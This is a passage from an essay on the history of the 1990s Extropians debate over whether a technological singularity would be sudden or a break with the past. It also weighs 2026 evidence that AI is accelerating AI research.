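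For example, if each gain is nine-tenths of the last, the gains total only ten times the first, but if each is a tenth larger than the last, the fiftieth alone is more than a hundred times the first. Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come before human level, when a program can tune its parts but does not understand its own design. He cited EURISKO, an earlier AI program that could not program new domains for itself, as a precedent. He predicted that a "sharp snap upwards" would follow and carry the program quickly past human intelligence before it halted. He conceded that More could be right, since humans all have roughly the same intelligence and this might be where every mind gets stuck. But he thought a machine would stay there for ten years at most.

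This model is better than the computing-power argument because it allows for failure, but it leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. If every round takes a month and produces the same gain as the last, the program has passed the Transcend Point as Yudkowsky defined it, yet its intelligence grows only linearly, as Sullivan suggested in 2005. Yudkowsky relied on positive feedback to make the rise sudden. In another 1998 message, he said that "even smooth functions turn sharp" with positive feedback, and asked why anyone would expect the trajectory to be slow. But positive feedback can also produce steady exponential growth, as in a savings account that earns compound interest.

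Sullivan and Yudkowsky argued directly about suddenness a week after their exchange on chips. Yudkowsky had cited the Big Bang, supernovas and crashing computers as evidence that the universe is full of sudden events. Sullivan replied that these events were simple and destructive, whereas the Singularity was supposed to be a sudden increase in complexity, which he found implausible. His distinction is enough to reject the analogies, but not to establish how quickly a machine could improve its own design.

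Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the value of equations. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side draw curves for the return on investment in intelligence, so that it could say which of its opponents' assumptions history had already refuted. Hanson had asked for something close to this fifteen years earlier.

### Evidence from AI research

AI companies now use their own models to build better ones, much as Sullivan's engineer used one chip to design the next. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent AI evaluation group, spent eleven weeks studying how much this had accelerated research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration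 to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubled rate shows that growing feedback can push progress above its old trend. This is evidence against expecting, as a reader of Sullivan might, that the trend will continue unchanged because it already includes some feedback. But growth would be explosive only if the rate kept rising, and a rate that doubles once and then stays constant only makes the trend steeper.

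METR measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, which raises the 1996 doubt about "power" again. Steady progress on such an index could correspond to linear or exponential growth in ability, depending on how much ability each point represents. Explosive growth is harder to hide by changing the scale, because a quantity that reaches infinity on a particular date also does so on a logarithmic scale.

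Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help the researchers must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so doubling overall progress through research alone means finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding them, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

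On these figures, a tenfold increase in the speed of labour only doubles the rate of progress. This would not have surprised Hanson, and it supports Sullivan's suspicion that smarter researchers would need much of their added ability just to keep going. Cotra also pointed out that AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace, since each improvement takes more work than the last. But if better models speed up the researchers by more than is needed to hold the pace, the acceleration could compound very quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

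Economists' models of research put the threshold in about the same place as the simple model above. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one in which computing power is fixed and AI systems improve their own software. Growth depends on the return to research, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the return is above one, growth is hyperbolic, or explosive. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, calls the result a "software-only singularity". The paper concludes that returns may be high enough for this, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

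Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini developed their own model in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a reply to philosophers who think the case for a singularity rests on unsupported assumptions about growth. By default, they assume that doubling effective computing power doubles the amount of research AI systems can do. This is debatable, since a thousand copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots. They argue that data from machine learning make strong growth plausible, but also defend a weaker form of the hypothesis, which they consider easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. Sullivan raised a similar possibility in 2005, when he left readers to decide whether a steady linear rise in intelligence would really be "less worldshaking" than an exponential one.

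## Would the singularity be a break with the past?

Sullivan also doubted that superhuman intelligence would be new. On 13 September 1998, a week into the open debate, he sent the Extropians a post titled *Singularity: been there, done that*. He argued that people had already built superhuman minds out of firms and markets, using language, money, writing and law.

### Firms as superhuman minds

Sullivan took the idea partly from a 1996 essay on what post-human life might be like, which Vinge had included among his replies to the commenters. Bacteria of very different kinds exchange genes, so a useful solution can outlive the bacteria in which it arose. Companies merge and split, and a failed company's knowledge can pass to others. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of reasoning machines that would likewise join into huge minds for hard problems and then break up into smaller ones. Sullivan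 was struck that the companies in this comparison already existed. He was also thinking of the "liquid intelligence" of Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commenters, who expected future minds to be temporary assemblies of small, specialised parts.

Sullivan explained his view with two comparisons to science fiction, which he called "literary abuse". In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge divides the galaxy into Zones, and the physics of each Zone limits how well machines can think and communicate. Civilisations in the High Beyond, one of the better Zones, sell goods that people in the Lower Beyond cannot make even when they understand them, in exchange for raw materials and art. According to Sullivan, individuals in both places are much alike, but faster communication in the High Beyond allows more complex organisation. He then described trade between the West and the rest of the world in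 almost the same sentences, replacing the physics with literacy, reliable contracts, secure property and a working price system.

On this account, one society can be far ahead of another without having better brains, and the other can understand its products even if it cannot copy them. But a country can change its institutions, which an ordinary civilisation cannot do with the physics of its Zone. Sullivan counted Japan as part of the West.

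The other comparison was with the Great Link in *Star Trek*, an ocean of shape-shifting beings who share their thoughts. Sullivan's equivalent was the "Great Market", in which people exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. Companies in Silicon Valley form, dissolve and recombine. Much larger structures formed to fight the Second World War and reach the Moon, and mostly broke up afterwards. Sullivan had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and concluded that people can already create superintelligences that produce "things our minds aren't big enough to grasp". The consciousness at the top is still human, but a chief executive's decisions rest on more work than any one person could do. Vinge had described something similar in his reply to Hanson, a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person but could draw on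 a vast inner organisation.

Sullivan considered what would change if engineers could link brains directly, and answered "Everything and not very much." Linking would be revolutionary for individuals and might do away with what it means to be human. Above the human level, he expected mainly greater efficiency, with lower training costs, a better match between thinkers and tasks, and perhaps more honesty, because the linked parts would have less self-interest. He thought the process would be the one the West already used. He also did not expect linked minds to be perfectly rational, since single human brains already produce slips of the tongue and contradictions.

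Sullivan ended by conceding that if the Singularity is simply the point beyond which a novelist cannot imagine stories, people could reach it by merging into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", though an economist might see only a modest rise in national product. This is a large concession, because many readers would regard the end of separate persons as the largest break in history, whatever happened to economic output.

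### Replies to the post

Finney answered with the example of the widely feared Y2K bug, a flaw that would make older programs misread the year 2000. Some pessimists argued that nobody could fix it because it was too complex for anyone to comprehend. Finney replied that people collectively already had "superhuman" capabilities, so the bug might still be manageable, though he allowed that it could prove catastrophic.

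The next day Hanson called Sullivan's approach "the right way to think about things". A market can rank minds by what employers will pay for their labour, so nobody has to understand a superintelligence to compare it with a person. Hanson then restated Vinge's Singularity as a claim about investment. In this version, spending on better hardware and software would raise the productivity of computer labour so fast that each further investment soon returned double, even when most of the economy was already devoted to such work. That last condition is hard to meet because investors tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns usually fall as more money follows. If each investment doubled in a year and everyone reinvested everything, the economy would double every year.

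Hanson also said he would be persuaded by an analysis that started from the historical returns on investment in computers, or in human mental skills, then identified what was going to change and showed why growth would become so much faster. METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic is relevant to the last two steps, but it concerns progress on benchmarks, not returns across an economy. An advantage of Hanson's version is that evidence could count against it. However, he quoted Sullivan's post only as far as the claim that the process would stay the same, and did not address the concession. Nor could anyone tell from a growth rate whether separate people still existed.

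Yudkowsky agreed that corporations have some non-human abilities but wanted to reserve "superintelligence" for "something a LOT greater than human". He distinguished the "Horizon", in which better tools and institutions speed up progress, from the "Transcendence", in which superintelligences remake the world. He divided the Horizon into phases by how long progress takes to double, from eons for hunter-gatherers to a few decades in the industrial age, and suggested that the quality of a society's corporations might determine its phase. He could therefore accept much of Sullivan's history and still expect a break with the past.

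He also pointed out that speed alone could cause one. A superintelligence no smarter than an ordinary corporation, but a thousand times faster, could make a year's technological progress in just under nine hours. This is a good reply to Sullivan, because a process can become overwhelmingly fast without changing in kind, even if waiting for deliveries and experiments slows it somewhat.

Sullivan's analogy has another weakness. A firm is made of human minds, so it may be a poor guide to a system whose parts exceed human ability. No list member seems to have raised this with him directly. Bailey (1998) came close in *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, which asked whether a superintelligence could do anything that billions of human-level minds could not do with enough time and resources. Bostrom replied to Bailey by repeating the distinction between faster minds and better ones, but did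 not apply it to firms.

No one understands the whole of a 747, but engineers understand its parts and can explain them to each other. If the parts of a system were beyond human ability, there might be no person who could explain them. Better parts could also make new kinds of organisation possible. Chimpanzees cooperate, but they could not have contracts or prices however they were organised, because those depend on language. Sullivan's conclusion that little would change above the human level is therefore reasonable if engineers improve only the way human minds are connected. To extend it to better minds, he needs his separate argument, based on Turing machines, that no mind differs from ours in kind.

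The historical precedent is also less reassuring than Sullivan made it sound. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed half-seriously that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and that it had ended by the close of 1918. By his account, technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, daily life had changed beyond recognition, and markets and bureaucracies had become vast, inhuman systems for processing information. Sullivan's Great Market extends what people can do, but Shalizi thought these systems treated people as disposable, including the people who made them up. If this was a Singularity, it was certainly a break with the past. The precedent therefore gives no reason to expect "not very much" of a break next time, only reason to think it would not be the first.

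### Horizon or singularity

On 16 September, Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence saying that one version of the Singularity happened centuries ago. Vinge was referring to "Metaman", the scenario in Gregory Stock's book of that name, in which humanity and its machines form a single superorganism. He thought it would involve a very gentle takeoff and had come to find it much more plausible.

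He still did not think Metaman was the most likely outcome. After calling it foolish to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff through a finely distributed network first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. Metaman ranked below both, level with the amplification of human intelligence. Vinge had illustrated the failure scenario with a mock law in which software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount. In that scenario, the Y2K bug, Finney's example of what people could handle together, was the first famous case of a problem that would keep defeating them.

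Vinge's message exasperated Hanson, who wrote, "O.K. Uncle." He had hoped for a specific concept to examine, and now thought Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, since Vinge treated their timing and speed as separate opinions.

Michael Lorrey, another list member, proposed that the singularity is just the horizon of what a person can imagine. As people become more intelligent they see further, so the horizon recedes and nobody ever reaches it. He thought some people alive in 1998 would already find internet culture superhumanly incomprehensible. Sullivan thought the singularity had already happened and Lorrey thought it never would, but both denied that one future date would divide history. Den Otter, also on the list, objected that the arrival of the first superintelligence would be a real event on a fixed date. He added that Lorrey's examples all concerned members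 of one species, whereas a superintelligence would be like an alien form of life.

Sullivan had made a point like Lorrey's in his comment for Hanson, where he called the Singularity "largely a matter of perspective". Progress bewilders anyone who doesn't keep up with it, such as a chimpanzee watching Cro-Magnon humans take over. But some people do keep up, and Sullivan found it implausible that even those causing the change would be unable to follow it. He thought the rest of humanity could probably keep up too. His argument is convincing for people who keep up by learning, but if they have to alter their brains, their success shows little about what unaltered humans can follow.

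On 19 September Vinge agreed that "horizon" was the better word for someone who became superhuman. He kept "singularity" partly because he expected a far greater change than at any past horizon, and partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. He did not think it natural to say that a four-cell embryo that becomes a child has merely moved past its horizon. He found it still harder to speak of "us" moving along if minds could split and merge like processes in a computer network. Sullivan had conceded something close to this six days earlier. He too thought that the dissolution of the self could count as a Singularity, though he did not expect it to make much difference to the economy.

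### What Sullivan accepted

Vinge was also more modest than some of his admirers. In the paragraph he addressed to Sullivan, he said he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or calculate effectively with infinite numbers, though he no longer thought such things "starkly impossible". Sullivan had never wanted to abolish the word "Singularity". In December 1996 he suggested defining it as a poetic term, no more rigorous than "sunrise", which people still use although they know that the Earth turns. In the same post he noted that some of the humans in Vinge's own post-Singularity stories seem more or less unaugmented, and that it is their tools that make no sense.

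Two days later Sullivan wrote that "singularity" could also be a technical term for science-fiction authors, since a future that people could understand afterwards might still be very hard to invent beforehand. He also said he would call it a Singularity if someone turned the Earth into a single brain to win at FreeCell, adding that it would be "very singular". He was joking, but the example shows that he did not make incomprehensibility a condition for using the term.

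Sullivan's 2005 essay began with James Nicoll, a reader who wanted optimistic stories set in space in the near future, with "no Singularity". That phrase could mean several things, and Sullivan gave a different verdict on each. He thought it perfectly reasonable to reject the Technorapture, in which everyone on Earth is uploaded within hours. He doubted that the process could be so fast or so universal, and dismissed the "mystical disappearance" that sometimes follows. He was also sceptical of the nanotechnology that the Technorapture usually relies on, Eric Drexler's proposed atom-by-atom manufacturing. In 1998 he had been neutral about it, because Drexler might have good equations but most chemists Sullivan knew laughed at the idea.

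The same doubt applied to stories about immortality and backup copies of people, but Sullivan suspected that readers would be unhappy with these even if another technology made them possible. He objected to the idea of intelligence that improves itself ever faster, since smarter minds might be harder to improve. That left enhanced intelligence itself, which he thought writers of scientifically serious fiction could not simply leave out. One way to enhance intelligence was to connect human minds, and he was more hopeful about this than he had been in 1998. He reasoned that if a mind is a society of simpler agents, then a society is a crude mind, and that thinking of it this way might lead to better companies and governments than the "recursive primate hierarchies" people tend to use.

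Sullivan thought this scepticism did not hold for genetic enhancement. Genes build the brain, with some influence from the environment, and he put the heritability of IQ at 80%. Parents could therefore create several embryos and choose among them using genes that correlate with intelligence, even if no one knew how those genes worked. Later, biologists might enlarge the brain, or parts of it, by altering the genes that control development. He acknowledged the health risks and ethical problems, but also saw "the temptation of making 300+ IQs".

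Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. High heritability supports the claim that choosing embryos could raise intelligence within the existing human range. It gives much less support to the possibility of minds far outside that range, for which Sullivan had to rely on the more speculative work on brain development. Justin Fang, another reader, objected that gene variants that help separately might do harm together. Sullivan asked how likely that was and said parents could at least pass on good combinations.

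Fang was also tired of seeing the Singularity depicted as inevitable and imminent, and gave Kurzweil's book as an example. Sullivan answered "Fair enough", but thought it about as implausible that cognitive science would achieve nothing of interest. When Fang pointed out that average IQ scores had been rising for decades without a Singularity, Sullivan called this a good point. He added that people living through such a gradual change might not notice it, and mentioned the argument that the Singularity "came and went a long time ago". Wayne Throop, another member of the group, replied to Fang by parodying the reasoning before the *Challenger* disaster, that the space shuttle had used the same O-rings for some time without a catastrophe.

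Sullivan concluded that all the meanings shared one idea, which he called "taking materialism seriously" in a second post. If bodies and brains are machines, people can learn how they work and then repair, improve and perhaps copy them. The immortality pill, the brain implant, the selected embryo and the upload are all applications of this idea. Materialism makes such changes possible in principle, but it does not imply that they will come soon, which Sullivan also believed, or that they will go far beyond the human range.

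In 1998 Sullivan said that people could change a great deal by changing their own species, but that this was "not the traditional Singularity". By 2005 he had made changing our own species the core of his definition of the Singularity. His definition is broader than Vinge's, since it covers a pill that stops ageing even if nobody becomes smarter. Vinge had agreed with Bostrom in 1998 that even nanotechnology would not lead to a Singularity without superintelligence.
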